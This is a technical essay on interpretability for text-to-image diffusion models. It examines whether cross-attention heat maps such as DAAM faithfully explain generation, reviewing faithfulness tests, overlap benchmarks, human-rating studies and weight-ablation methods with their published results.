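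Word probabilities cause a subtler problem. Averaging over positions makes the information small, so the redundancy is probably just the information from whichever word BERT finds more probable. If that word is "doctor" in both prompts, the scores measure how much "doctor" alone changes the denoiser's guesses for a picture of a man and for a picture of a woman. This may well be related to bias, but it isn't redundancy. If the surprisals are instead 7 for "male", 8 for "doctor" and 9 for "female", the score in the "male" column measures the information from "male", while the score in the "female" column measures the information from "doctor".

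The results for ethnicity are less clear. "Athlete" scores 0.321 with "Black" and at most 0.167 with the other three groups. Dewan and colleagues also cite "engineer" as stereotypically Asian, but it scores only 0.156 with "Asian" and 0.126 with "Black". Averaged over all occupations, "Black" scores 0.133 and the other groups score between 0.233 and 0.255. Dewan and colleagues conclude that the model is less likely to generate Black people in any occupation.

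Redundancy doesn't show that, because every prompt in the study names the person's ethnicity. "Black" is also an ordinary colour word, so BERT could easily rate it as more probable than most occupations. The low average would then mainly reflect how little "black" by itself helps to predict a picture of a person. A more direct test would use prompts that name only the occupation, generate many pictures for each, and count who appears in them.

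## The case for doubt: why a convincing map may not describe the model

When a heat map for "bed" highlights the bed, its convincing appearance is weak evidence about how the generator works, because a segmentation network with no connection to the generator could draw the same map. Researchers who study language models and image classifiers have argued over this problem for years and have developed several tests of whether a map describes the model. However, random maps score highly on some of these tests, and most of the tests are difficult to apply to a diffusion model.

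### The dispute over attention in language models

In *Attention is not Explanation* (2019), Jain and Wallace tested attention weights in models that classify texts or answer questions. They compared the weights with two other measures of a word's importance, gradients and the effect of deleting the word, and the agreement was often weak. They also often found very different attention weights that would have led to almost the same prediction. Jain and Wallace argued that if two incompatible sets of weights lead to the same answer, neither set can be the explanation.

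Wiegreffe and Pinter replied the same year with *Attention is not not Explanation*. They objected that Jain and Wallace had picked the alternative weights separately for each text, without requiring any model to produce them. They therefore trained whole models to make the same predictions with different attention, which is harder. They also replaced the learned weights with uniform ones and found that attention hardly mattered on some of the datasets, which therefore couldn't settle the question. Wu, Kang and colleagues (2024), in *On the Faithfulness of Vision Transformer Explanations*, summarise the reply as arguing that attention is interpretable under certain circumstances.

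The argument about alternative weights carries over to cross-attention fairly directly. A layer's output at image position $i$ is $\sum_k A_{ik}v_k$, so another set of weights $A'$ gives the same output whenever

$$\sum_k (A'_{ik}-A_{ik})\,v_k = 0.$$

Suppose "hospital" and "bed" had identical value vectors. In the toy table from earlier, their weights on the mattress were 0.24 and 0.67. Swapping these weights would leave the output unchanged, but the map for "bed" would become dim on the mattress. Real value vectors are rarely identical, but if the prompt has at least two more tokens than a value vector has entries, there is always some way to change the weights that leaves the output exactly the same.

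Wiegreffe and Pinter's objection also applies here. The network did not compute the swapped weights, and it may be unable to produce them even if they would work at one position, because it uses the same query and key matrices for thousands of image positions and every possible prompt. The dispute does show that a bright mattress in a DAAM map isn't enough to conclude that the picture would have changed if the weight had gone to another word, though it doesn't show that the map is wrong about the weights.

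Jain and Wallace's comparison with gradients and deletion is harder to repeat for image diffusion models, where the output to explain is thousands of values instead of a text classifier's single score.

### Tests for image classifiers

A heat map for a classifier scores the pixels of the input picture by how much they mattered for the predicted class. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo et al., 2018) tested such maps by replacing the network's learned weights with random numbers and computing the maps again. The randomised network retains nothing it learned, so if its map still outlines a dog in the photograph, the outline must come from the edges in the photograph or the structure of the network. The paper ran a similar check with networks trained on shuffled labels. Some popular methods were insensitive to the weights or the labels.

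Weight randomisation can only rule maps out, because a map may change completely when the weights are randomised and still leave out half of what the network relies on.

Deletion and insertion curves are a more demanding test. A deletion curve plots the classifier's confidence as pixels are removed, highest-scoring first. A good map should make the confidence fall quickly, which gives a small area under the curve. For example, if a picture has four patches, the confidence starts at 0.9, and removing the patches in one map's order gives 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, the area is 0.375. If another map's order gives 0.8, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.1, the area is 0.625, so the first order is better. An insertion curve starts from an empty picture and restores the highest-scoring pixels first, so a larger area is better.

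"Removing" a pixel means putting something else in its place. A photograph with black squares in it is unlike anything in the training data, so the confidence may collapse because the picture is strange. For one photograph of a bird, Wu, Kang and colleagues show that the confidence dropped by more than 0.9 after the top 30% of pixels were removed, whether the pixels were ranked by a good map, a map of raw attention weights or a random map.

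Hooker and colleagues (2019) proposed RemOve And Retrain (ROAR), which deletes the highest-scoring pixels from the pictures and trains a new classifier on what is left. Because the new classifier is trained on pictures with missing pixels, a loss of accuracy should mean that the deleted pixels contained useful information. Several well-known attribution methods did little better than ranking pixels at random.

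But the shape of the holes can reveal the label. If a map marks every bicycle precisely, removing the marked pixels leaves a bicycle-shaped hole, and the retrained network can infer the label from that shape. Its accuracy stays high, so the precise map gets a bad score. Rong and colleagues (2022), who identified this leak, proposed filling the holes with values estimated from the neighbouring pixels to make the pictures look more natural and the holes harder to detect. ROAR also requires training a new network for every method tested.

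### How the choice of test changes the result

Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, compared four ways of removing parts of an image. Their vision transformer sorted breast MRI scans into no lesion, benign and malignant. They used 1,022 scans, 116 of them for testing, and compared seven explanation methods. Three of the removal methods replaced patches with black, white or the darkest value in the scan. The fourth, attention masking, blocks a patch inside the transformer's attention computation, so it needs no replacement value.

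Here are some of the areas under their deletion curves. A smaller area is better. Grad-CAM and HiResCAM combine the network's internal features with gradients of the class score. Gradient Attention Rollout combines attention weights across layers with gradients of the same kind.

| Way of removing patches | Random order | Grad-CAM | Gradient Attention Rollout | HiResCAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.355 | 0.347 | 0.346 | 0.358 |
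| White | 0.409 | 0.332 | 0.342 | 0.383 |
| Darkest value in the scan | 0.476 | 0.323 | 0.327 | 0.388 |
| Attention masking | 0.512 | 0.336 | 0.336 | 0.417 |

Poolpol and colleagues' table suggests that how one removes patches affects whether the maps appear to be any good, more than it affects how the methods rank. They conclude that the ranking itself depends strongly on the removal method, but Grad-CAM and Gradient Attention Rollout lead in every row, with differences between the two well within the margin of error, and HiResCAM is always behind both. With black patches, HiResCAM does slightly worse than a random order and the other two barely beat it. With attention masking, all three beat a random order by a wide margin. A researcher who tried only black patches might have rejected all three methods.

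They also found that much of a method's success came from being given a class to explain. When they averaged the maps over all three classes, Grad-CAM's area with attention masking rose from 0.336 to 0.475, close to the 0.512 of a random order. This matters for image generators because they have no class score to explain.

In *F-Fidelity*, Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024) evaluated the faithfulness tests themselves. To create maps with a known ranking, they mixed noise into the maps of an established method at proportions of 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1, assuming that more noise makes a map worse. A good test should then rank the six versions from least to most noisy.

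F-Fidelity fine-tunes the classifier on pictures with randomly chosen holes, so the holes carry no information about any map. During the test, it removes a random selection of the marked pixels, and never more than were missing from a picture during fine-tuning. Suppose the limit is 10% of a 32 by 32 picture, or 102 pixels. If a map marks 512 pixels and the plan is to remove half of them, F-Fidelity removes 102 instead of 256.

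The table gives the rank correlation with the known order when the tests remove the most important pixels first. A correlation of −1 means a perfect ranking, and +1 means a perfectly reversed one. R-Fidelity is an earlier test that also removes a random selection, but without fine-tuning.

| Pictures and original maps | Plain deletion | Retraining (ROAR) | R-Fidelity | F-Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
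| CIFAR-100, SmoothGrad Squared | −0.68 | −0.66 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| CIFAR-100, Grad-CAM | 0.81 | 0.99 | 0.20 | −0.60 |
| Tiny ImageNet, SmoothGrad Squared | −0.69 | −0.83 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| Tiny ImageNet, Grad-CAM | −0.97 | 0.63 | −1.00 | −1.00 |

For Grad-CAM on CIFAR-100, retraining ranked the maps almost exactly backwards, with pure noise near the top. Even F-Fidelity scored only −0.60. But all four tests ranked the maps correctly in every row when they removed the least important pixels first. This precaution takes little extra work, since it only means running the same test in the other direction.

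F-Fidelity has its own drawback, because the fine-tuned classifier is no longer quite the model that the maps were made to explain. The experiment also shows only that a test can detect added noise, not that it can identify the more faithful of two clean maps that disagree.

Wu, Kang and colleagues instead divide the pixels into groups by score, remove one group at a time while leaving the others in place, and compare the groups in pairs. A pair counts in the map's favour if removing the group with the higher score $s$ causes the larger drop in confidence, and against it otherwise. Each pair is weighted by the difference between the scores. The result, which they call SaCo, runs from −1 to 1.

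For example, suppose three groups have scores of 5, 3 and 1 and cause drops of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.1. The pair with scores 5 and 3 is in the wrong order and counts −2. The other two pairs are in the right order and count +4 and +2. The total is 4 out of a possible 8, so SaCo is 0.5.

A random map should get a SaCo of about zero, and in experiments on three datasets it did. On the older measures, random maps scored about as well as leading methods and sometimes better. Integrated Gradients, a gradient-based method, ranked first when the most important pixels were removed first, but last when the order was reversed.

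Their attention results are the most relevant here. On ImageNet, attention weights scored 0.18 from the last layer and 0.25 from all layers combined. Adding gradients raised these scores to 0.38 and 0.46. DAAM combines layers but uses no gradients. The scores come from self-attention maps in classifiers, so they don't transfer to cross-attention, but they are a reason not to assume that adding up weights is enough.

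### Why diffusion models are harder to test

A classifier's map scores the pixels of the input image, so a researcher can delete the marked pixels and see how the output changes. A DAAM map takes a word from the prompt, such as "bed", and scores positions in the generated image. Erasing those positions from the finished image removes the bed, but it doesn't test how the word affected the image.

One could delete the word and compare the two pictures, but that test needs its own section. Using attention masking to block the word only where its map is brightest would be closer to the deletion curve. In the toy table, the mattress had weights of 0.09 for "woman", 0.24 for "hospital" and 0.67 for "bed". If we block "bed" and let the softmax rescale the rest, "woman" gets 0.27 and "hospital" gets 0.73. The test then measures the loss of "bed" combined with a threefold increase in "hospital". Without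 the rescaling, the weights would add up to only 0.33, which never happens in the trained network.

Whatever one blocks, the model generates another picture, which must be reduced to a number to plot a deletion curve. Comparing the new picture with the original pixel by pixel is easy, but shifts in layout can again dominate the result. Using a detector's confidence score for "bed" avoids this, but the score would miss the word's effects on the rest of the picture, and the detector is a second network with its own errors.

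A DAAM map is a sum over about 30 denoising steps, which adds another complication. If one blocks the word at a single step, later steps may make up for the change, and the map will seem to have marked unimportant positions. Blocking it at every step makes the picture differ after the first step, so by the tenth the bed may be taking shape somewhere else, while the blocked positions still come from a map of the original run.

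The random starting noise is another problem. *Attention, May I Have Your Decision?* (2026) points out that when a prompt leaves something open, the model settles it from this noise, and cites evidence that the noise strongly affects the outcome in general. For the prompt "a woman in a hospital", one seed may give a bed and another a corridor. Using the same seed for both runs makes the comparison clean, but the result applies only to that seed. A fair test would repeat the comparison over many seeds and report the spread. With 50 seeds, a deletion curve of 20 points already needs 1,000 pictures for one word in one prompt.

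Unnatural inputs are also a problem when a block of the latent is set to zero. At α = −4 a latent is almost pure noise, with values scattered around zero, so a block of exact zeros is unlike anything the denoiser was trained on. Fresh noise of the right strength would be a more natural replacement at that stage, but at α = 4 the replacement would have to be a believable piece of a nearly clean picture.

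The situation is partly better for prompts. Training with randomly blanked prompts, which Ho and Salimans introduced for guidance, teaches the model to denoise without any prompt, but not with a word missing from the prompt. "A woman in a hospital" is a normal caption, but Kong and colleagues' "a person holding an ___" is not, and some of the change in the denoiser's prediction may come from the broken sentence.

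Retraining is the least practical of the tests because it would require training a large image generator again for every explanation method, and a generator trained on pictures with holes would learn to reproduce the holes. The fine-tuning step of F-Fidelity seems easier to adapt, for example by dropping random words from the captions. The maps would then need to be recomputed for the fine-tuned generator, since it may use words differently from the original.

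### Attempts to adapt the tests

*Explaining Generative Diffusion Models via Visual Analysis for Interpretable Decision-Making Process* (Park, Ju and Lee, 2024) adapts two classifier methods to Stable Diffusion's U-Net and runs deletion and insertion tests on the results. Both original methods need a target, such as the score for "dog", but the denoiser has none.

Their first method, DF-RISE, covers the noisy latent with many random masks. For each mask $M_n$ it runs the denoiser $f$ on the masked latent and compares the output with the output for the full latent $R$. The map is the sum of the masks, each weighted by the similarity of the two outputs:

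$$S = \sum_n s\big(f(R\odot M_n),\,f(R)\big)\,M_n.$$

Here $\odot$ means multiplying position by position, and $s$ is the part of SSIM that compares structure, which works much like a correlation. A position scores highly if the denoiser's output tends to keep its structure when that position stays visible. The other method, DF-CAM, weights the network's internal features by gradients, as Grad-CAM does, but uses the sum of all the output values instead of a class score.

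Neither DF-RISE nor DF-CAM produces a map for a particular word. DF-RISE shows which parts of the noisy picture the denoiser depends on at one step, whatever the prompt. DF-CAM's target, the sum of the denoiser's output values, is also questionable, because the output is an estimate of noise, whose positive and negative values largely cancel. It isn't clear why a horse in the picture should make that sum larger.

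In the deletion test, Park, Ju and Lee removed pixels in order of importance and measured the FID between the damaged and original pictures. They used 1,000 captions and compared their methods with a random order and with LIME, which scores whole segments of a picture. A higher FID means more damage, so a good map should give a large area under the FID curve for deletion and a small one for insertion.

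| Method | Deletion (higher is better) | Insertion (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.655 | 0.641 |
| LIME | 0.595 | 0.693 |
| DF-RISE | 0.804 | 0.593 |
| DF-CAM | 0.701 | 0.553 |

On this reading, both new methods beat a random order and LIME doesn't. The published table's caption gives the opposite directions, which would make LIME the best method and put the new ones below random. The caption is probably a mistake, since the column headings and the discussion both fit the first reading.

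A more serious concern is that the test score may depend only on the picture. Park, Ju and Lee describe comparing pictures with and without the marked pixels, but they don't mention running the denoiser again after removing them. If they didn't rerun it, any map that covers the most distinctive parts of the picture, such as the horse's head, would score well, even one drawn by hand.

Their third tool intervenes in the generation itself by placing most of the 30 steps either early or late in the process, then compares the pictures. Across 50 prompts such as "car moving down the street", moving from evenly spaced steps to mostly early ones lowered the score for how well the picture matched the subject ("car") from 21.6 to 20.0 and raised the score for the object ("the street") from 17.6 to 18.5. These differences are small and come without error estimates, but they at least show how the generator's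 output changes when the process is altered.

Dey and Saikia (2026), in *Explainability in Generative Medical Diffusion Models*, report a "faithfulness score" for a diffusion model that they trained on 11,860 breast MRI images. They wanted to trace generated scans to training examples, not to words. They applied networks that compare a scan with a set of prototypes, which are typical patches learned from the training data. Each prototype $p_j$ gets an influence $\text{NIS}_j$ from a softmax over its similarity to the generated scan $x$. The score for $m$ prototypes is

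$$F(x) = \frac1m\sum_{j=1}^m \text{NIS}_j(x)\cdot\text{corr}(p_j,x),$$

where corr is the correlation between the prototype and the matching region of the scan. The best of three prototype networks, EPPNet, scored 0.1534, ahead of ProtoPool at 0.1420 and PPNet at 0.0965.

Dey and Saikia present this as a measure of how well the explanation matches the generative process. But the formula's only input from the diffusion model is the finished scan, so a different generator that produced the same scan would get the same score. Testing whether a training example influenced a scan would require retraining the generator without that example, or estimating the effect of doing so.

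The scores are also hard to interpret. The influences add up to 1 and a correlation can't exceed 1, so the sum is at most 1 and $F$ is at most $1/m$. With ten prototypes, the highest possible score would be 0.1. If the formula is correct as printed, EPPNet's 0.1534 is possible only with six prototypes or fewer, and scores from networks with different numbers of prototypes aren't comparable.

Weight randomisation would need less adaptation than either of these. A denoiser with random weights can't generate a picture, but one can add noise to a photograph of a hospital bed and compute the map for "bed" with both the trained and the random denoiser. Helbling and colleagues and Kong and colleagues already compute their maps from noisy photographs. For DAAM, it would be informative to randomise only the matrices that produce the queries and keys, one layer at a time. If a neat outline of the bed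 remained, it couldn't be evidence of a learned link between the word and the picture. This check is worth running because the padding tokens in *Seg4Diff* had high weights over whole objects even though the prompt contained no words.

### Measuring what the network's parts do

Some researchers avoid these problems by switching off parts of the network and seeing what the model can no longer generate. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Diffusion Models* (2025) switches off circuits, which are groups of components that work together. Nguyen, Phan and Doan (2024), in *Unveiling Concept Attribution in Diffusion Models*, switch off individual weights in Stable Diffusion 1.4.

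They start from a number $J$ that measures how strongly the model expresses a concept $c$, such as "parachute". For finding the weights that support the concept, they use the squared distance between the denoiser's guesses with and without it:

$$J = \mathbb{E}\,\|\epsilon_\theta(x_\alpha)-\epsilon_\theta(x_\alpha,c)\|^2.$$

Kong and colleagues add up essentially this quantity over noise levels to get $i^o$. They split it by image position to make a map, whereas Nguyen, Phan and Doan split it by weight.

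Switching off hundreds of millions of weights one by one would take far too long. They therefore estimate the effect of setting weight $w_i$ to zero from the slope of $J$:

$$\text{score}_i = w_i\,\frac{\partial J}{\partial w_i}.$$

If a weight is 0.5 and the slope of $J$ is 0.2, the predicted drop in $J$ from setting the weight to zero is 0.1. One backward pass gives these estimates for all the weights. Each estimate treats $J$ as a straight line, which can be badly wrong for a large change in the weight. For $J = w^2$ at $w = 1$, the predicted drop is 2, while the true drop is 1.

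To check the straight-line estimate, Nguyen and colleagues switched off small random sets of weights 1,000 times and found a good correlation between the predicted and actual changes in $J$. Most maps in this field lack such a direct test against the model. However, random sets consist mostly of unimportant weights, and the estimate is more likely to fail for the extreme scores that matter most.

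They then switched off the 0.1% of weights with the highest scores for each of ten classes, generated 500 pictures per class, and let a classifier decide what the pictures showed. Some of the results, in percent of pictures classified correctly:

| Class | This class, before | This class, after | Other classes, before | Other classes, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French horn | 98.6 | 4.4 | 75.9 | 70.9 |
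| Parachute | 96.2 | 2.0 | 76.2 | 68.9 |
| Golf ball | 95.8 | 4.2 | 76.2 | 73.3 |
| Garbage truck | 85.6 | 3.8 | 77.4 | 63.7 |
| Church | 76.2 | 1.6 | 78.4 | 73.5 |

The scores clearly identify weights that matter for the class. The evidence is weaker for Nguyen and colleagues' further conclusion that the model's knowledge of a concept is localised in a small number of weights, and that removing them leaves other concepts unaffected. Accuracy on the other classes fell by 3 to 14 points across the ten experiments. An attack that searches for unusual prompts could still make the edited model draw a parachute in 56% of attempts and a church in 48%, so some of the knowledge must have survived.

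Successful erasure also does not show that a concept is stored in the deleted weights. RECE, an existing method that rewrites cross-attention layers, erased nine of the ten classes completely and in every case damaged the other classes less than the new method did. Nguyen and colleagues themselves cite a finding that editing a language model's layers can change the facts it produces even when a causal analysis had not singled out those layers.

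They also found weights that suppress a concept. To identify them, they replaced $J$ with the negative of the prompted denoising error on five photographs of the class. Switching off the weights with the most negative scores raised the share of recognisable cassette players from 7.2% to 27.6%, and that of chain saws from 69.0% to 98.2%. An attention map cannot show such an effect, because attention weights are never negative.

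Component scores have their own problems as explanations, however. Even 0.1% of the weights is probably hundreds of thousands of numbers, which nobody can read as an explanation. The weights are also selected for a concept, so they are the same for every parachute the model draws and can't explain why one particular picture has a parachute in the corner.

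## Do object outlines and human ratings test a map?

Tang and colleagues reason that if DAAM is accurate, its map for a noun should match the object's outline. They tested this on generated pictures, asked people to rate maps for other kinds of words, and concluded that the two studies prove the method correct. Kong and colleagues ran a similar test on photographs but argue that neither attention nor information fits the goal of outlining objects, because a word can be informative about pixels outside the object and carry little information about many pixels inside it. The two groups disagree about whether the region a word refers to is also the region it influences.

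### DAAM against hand-drawn outlines

Tang and colleagues generated two sets of 100 pictures with Stable Diffusion 2.0. They used ordinary COCO captions as prompts for one set. For the other, they randomly swapped nouns between captions, which produced odd scenes that were unlikely to appear in the model's training data. Two annotators then used Photoshop to paint a mask over the object for each countable noun in the prompt, if the object was present. One annotated 75 pictures from each set and the other annotated the remaining 25. No picture was annotated by both, so their agreement can't be measured.

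Here are the main mIoU scores, in percent. The 80 classes are the ones that COCO labels.

| Method | COCO captions, 80 classes | COCO captions, all nouns | Swapped nouns, 80 classes | Swapped nouns, all nouns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marking the whole image | 20.4 | 21.1 | 19.5 | 19.3 |
| STEGO | 35.8 | 53.6 | 42.9 | 54.5 |
| DAAM, τ = 0.4 | 64.8 | 60.7 | 60.8 | 58.3 |
| CLIPSeg | 78.6 | 71.6 | 74.6 | 70.9 |
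| Mask R-CNN | 82.9 | 32.1 | 76.4 | 31.2 |

STEGO learns to segment pictures without labels. CLIPSeg and Mask R-CNN both learned from outlines drawn by people, but CLIPSeg accepts any phrase, while Mask R-CNN can segment only the 80 classes in its training data.

Marking the whole image gives an IoU equal to the share of the picture that the object covers, so the objects here cover about a fifth of the picture on average. DAAM beats that baseline by 44 points, although nobody trained Stable Diffusion to outline objects. The maps are therefore not random blotches. Swapping the nouns lowers DAAM's score by only a few points, so the maps don't depend on familiar scenes either. Tang and colleagues compared the thresholds on these pictures, but the choice hardly matters, with an IoU of 64.7 at τ = 0.3 and 59.0 at τ = 0.5.

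DAAM probably outperforms STEGO partly because it is given the prompt, as Tang and colleagues acknowledge. The test also leaves out every word whose object the model failed to draw, such as the missing zebra, although that is when a user would most want an explanation.

### What the human raters judged

For words without an outline, such as "running" or "blue", Tang and colleagues used human ratings. They drew 200 words from each of the 14 most common parts of speech in COCO captions, which gave 2,800 word-prompt pairs, and generated a picture and a map for each pair. Fifty workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk took part. They saw the picture, the map and the prompt, with the word in red, and rated how well the highlighting reflected the word on a five-point scale from "bad" to "excellent". They could instead answer that the picture was too poor or the word too abstract. Three workers rated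 each pair, and Tang and colleagues used the median rating.

Raters scored maps for adjectives, verbs, nouns and proper nouns close to "good" or slightly above it, and maps for numerals and adverbs closer to "fair". Over 90% of the ratings for the first group and over 80% for the second were at least "fair".

Those figures cover only six of the 14 parts of speech. Tang and colleagues discarded a pair if any of its three raters called the word too abstract, which left too few pairs for the other eight, including articles and prepositions. The averages therefore describe words that people found easy to see in a picture.

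The raters also had nothing to compare the maps with. In a picture of people running, they might have rated a map for "people" just as highly if it had been labelled "running". Tang and colleagues concede that the map for "quickly" could conceivably explain "running" too, but reply that they wanted to demonstrate plausibility, not to compare the quality of maps. They say that without the study, the maps for such words could have been "meaningless blotches".

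That is a fair description of what they showed, since human ratings can't measure faithfulness. Even the plausibility result would have been stronger with a control that showed some raters the map of another word from the same prompt and checked whether the ratings fell.

### Attention and information on photographs

Kong and colleagues used real photographs from COCO, which already supplies object outlines. They kept only the cases where the caption names a labelled object, which left 6,927 combinations of photograph, caption and object across 79 categories. They produced each method's heat maps with Stable Diffusion 2.1 and converted them into regions using a single cutoff per method. They chose the cutoff that gave the highest mIoU, so every score below is a best case.

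| Method | 50 steps | 100 steps | 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marking the whole image | 14.9 | 14.9 | 14.9 |
| Conditional mutual information (CMI) | 32.3 | 33.2 | 33.6 |
| Attention (DAAM) | 34.5 | 34.9 | 35.4 |
| Attention and information combined | 42.5 | 42.7 | 42.8 |

Attention beats CMI by about 2 points. With this many cases the difference is unlikely to be chance, but it is small compared with the gap between either method and a good segmenter. Kong and colleagues attribute the difference to DAAM merging coarse and fine layers, which fills in whole objects, whereas CMI emphasises details specific to the object.

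The combined method seems to change how DAAM collects attention weights rather than add a CMI map to an attention map, so its name is misleading. According to the paper's appendix, plain DAAM collects the weights while a sampler moves through the noise levels in sequence. The combined version draws noise levels independently, adds fresh noise to the photograph at each one, and collects the weights there. The CMI calculation collects the denoiser's predictions in the same way. With a single step, there is no sequence to follow, and the two versions of DAAM score almost the same, at 37.9 and 38.0.

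If that reading is correct, the 8-point improvement comes from better noisy inputs. It would still be useful for sharpening attention maps of photographs, but it wouldn't be evidence that attention and information capture complementary parts of a word's influence.

### Why the same method scores 65 and 35

DAAM scored 64.8 in Tang and colleagues' test and about 35 in Kong and colleagues' test. The tests differed in almost every way, but other published scores help to separate the causes of the difference.

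| Pictures | Source of the outlines | Model | DAAM's mIoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated, one kind of animal each | Segmentation tool | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 75.4 |
| Generated from COCO captions | Two annotators | Stable Diffusion 2.0 | 64.8 |
| ImageNet photographs, one main object | Dataset | Stable Diffusion XL | 64.6 |
| ImageNet photographs, one main object | Dataset | Stable Diffusion 2 | 47.6 |
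| PascalVOC photographs, one class | Dataset | Stable Diffusion 2 | 45.0 |
| COCO photographs | Dataset | Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 34.5 to 35.4 |

The top row comes from Park and colleagues, and the ImageNet and PascalVOC rows from Helbling and colleagues.

Differences between the pictures probably explain most of the drop. Among the rows that use a version of Stable Diffusion 2, the score falls by 17 to 20 points from generated pictures to photographs of one main object, and by another 10 to 13 from those photographs to everyday COCO scenes. When the model generates a picture of a bed, DAAM reads the attention weights that helped place the bed, whereas with a photograph the model has to locate a bed that it didn't generate.

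COCO objects are also smaller. Judging by the whole-image scores, they cover about 15% of the photograph, compared with 20% in the generated set. A blurry edge lowers the IoU more for a small object. If a map spills over the outline by one position on every side, a square object of 20 by 20 positions gets a region of 22 by 22 and an IoU of 0.83, while an object of 6 by 6 gets a region of 8 by 8 and an IoU of 0.56.

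The two ImageNet rows differ only in the model, so they show how much the choice of model can matter. But that choice can't explain much of the difference between Tang's and Kong's results, which came from versions 2.0 and 2.1. How they ran the model matters more. Tang and colleagues generated images with a guidance scale of 7.5, while Kong and colleagues switched guidance off. The combined method shows that the handling of noise alone makes a difference of about 8 points.

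The effect of the masks is harder to estimate because nobody has scored the same maps against both hand-drawn outlines made for the test, which Tang and colleagues used, and COCO's existing annotations, which Kong and colleagues used. Park and colleagues made their masks with an automatic tool, so their score of 75.4 measures agreement with another network. That score also comes from an older model than the others, which again suggests that simple pictures lead to high scores.

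Even the cutoff can change a result drastically. Helbling and colleagues cut each map at its mean value, but they also report mean average precision, which needs no cutoff because it depends only on how a map ranks the positions. On the PascalVOC photographs with one class, their ConceptAttention scores 76.5 in mIoU, against 56.0 for DAAM on Stable Diffusion XL. In mean average precision, the scores are 90.2 and 88.3. Most of the 20-point gap in mIoU therefore seems to come from where the cutoff falls rather than from how the maps rank the positions.

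DAAM scored only 11.0 on photographs with several classes, partly because the scoring rule was different. The test assigned each position to the concept with the highest score, which suits DAAM badly because it maps one word at a time.

### How a faithful map can fail the test

Kong and colleagues give two reasons why an accurate map might not match an object's outline. Some of the evidence for the object may lie outside it, like an aeroplane's vapour trail, and some parts of the object may be more informative than others. Their maps for "horse" concentrate on the face. A brown flank looks much the same under any description of the animal, and the denoiser can often fill it in from neighbouring positions.

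Suppose an aeroplane covers 20 positions in an image. The word changes the denoiser's predictions at 12 of them, around the nose, wings and tail, and at 8 more positions on the vapour trail. A perfectly faithful map marks the 20 positions where the predictions change. Its overlap with the aeroplane's outline is 12 positions and their union is 28, so its IoU is 0.43. A map that copies the outline scores 1, although it marks 8 positions where the word had no effect and misses the 8 on the vapour trail.

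The opposite error, in which a map scores well despite having no connection to the generator, is at least as serious. CLIPSeg doesn't use Stable Diffusion's attention weights, yet it outscored DAAM, which does, in every column of the hand-drawn test. Overlap therefore doesn't measure how well a map explains Stable Diffusion.

One baseline in Helbling and colleagues' comparison is the attention of DINO, a vision network whose maps don't depend on any word. It scores 69.4 on ImageNet, ahead of DAAM on Stable Diffusion XL (64.6) and just behind ConceptAttention (71.0). When a photograph has one main object, a method can score nearly as well by finding whatever stands out as by using the word. High scores on such pictures therefore can't show that a method has connected the right word with the right region.

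Helbling and colleagues also remark that their maps sometimes look better than the human outlines. If so, the outlines are a weak reference for judging the maps.

Researchers who study classifiers have started to distinguish plausibility from faithfulness explicitly. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) states that localisation scores conflate the two, and that a map can have a perfect IoU while the model relies on features outside the box. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) lists IoU among its plausibility measures and uses a separate deletion test for fidelity, which tracks the model's predicted class, whether or not the prediction was correct.

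*On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (2025) took explanation maps for medical image classifiers and set every score outside an expert's outline to zero, so the maps marked only tissue inside it. If the classifiers relied on the outlined tissue, deleting the highest-scoring pixels should have sharply reduced their confidence, but it didn't on any of the datasets. The classifiers may have relied on other tissue, or the deletions may have disturbed them in unintended ways, and the experiment can't show which. Agreement with an expert's outline therefore doesn't establish that a map is faithful. Because the deletions themselves may have affected the result, the paper doesn't accept the deletion test as a measure of medically meaningful faithfulness either.

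### What a bad score means

The overlap test can still give reason to doubt a map, such as a map for "bed" that misses the bed altogether. The model usually draws a bed because the prompt asked for one. If the map is bright on the ceiling and dark on the bed, it is more likely that the code has a bug or the method is useless than that the word subtly influenced the ceiling.

*Seg4Diff* best supports this reply. The ninth layer of Stable Diffusion 3 outlines objects best, and it is also one of the layers where blurring the attention breaks the match between prompt and picture. The value vectors of its text tokens are also unusually large relative to those of its image tokens, so the attention weights on words have more effect. In this model, then, the layer that outlines objects best also seems to have a real influence on the picture.

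*Seg4Diff* trains that layer's attention to match outlines, using 10,000 pictures with masks. Better pictures after this training would suggest that matching outlines has something to do with how the model works. After training on COCO pictures, CLIPScore, which measures how well a picture fits its caption, rose from 26.06 to 26.23 on COCO prompts and from 28.34 to 28.56 on another set. These gains are very small, and the score for placing objects correctly relative to one another in the plane fell slightly, from 0.244 to 0.230. The baseline apparently had no extra training, so the additional pictures and captions could have produced the gains without the outlines.

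The reply also has exceptions. In Kong and colleagues' hospital and turboprop examples, a CMI map should be dark on the bed and on the aircraft, because the rest of the caption already implies them. A low overlap score is a good reason to look for a mistake in an attention map or in the map of a word on its own, but for a CMI map one first has to rule out this explanation.

This makes overlap useful as a screening test, especially when a method fails on hundreds of ordinary nouns, but it is a poor way to rank methods that pass. For example, attention's 2-point advantage over CMI on photographs doesn't show that attention is more faithful.

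### Overlap in recent benchmarks, and a test that could settle the matter

Researchers still use overlap widely, partly because attention maps have gained a second use. *Making Training-Free Diffusion Segmentors Scale with the Generative Power* (2026) describes how they went from a tool for diagnosing image generators to a way of segmenting pictures without training a new network. Overlap with outlines is an appropriate measure of segmentation, but it becomes a problem when researchers treat the score as evidence about explanations. Helbling and colleagues, for instance, call segmentation a natural way to assess the accuracy of their maps, and Park and colleagues present a higher mIoU as an improvement in interpretability.

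*Does FLUX Already Know How to Perform Physically Plausible Image Composition?* (2025) uses the same measure more carefully. It generated 100 pictures with Flux from prompts such as "a dog is sleeping on a couch", averaged the attention maps in each of the network's 57 blocks over 20 steps, and compared the results with masks from SAM, a general segmentation network. The last block that keeps text and image in separate streams had the most accurate maps, in the sense that they best reflected the object's location. A tool for placing objects in pictures needs this kind of accuracy, but the result doesn't show that this block has the most influence on where the object goes.

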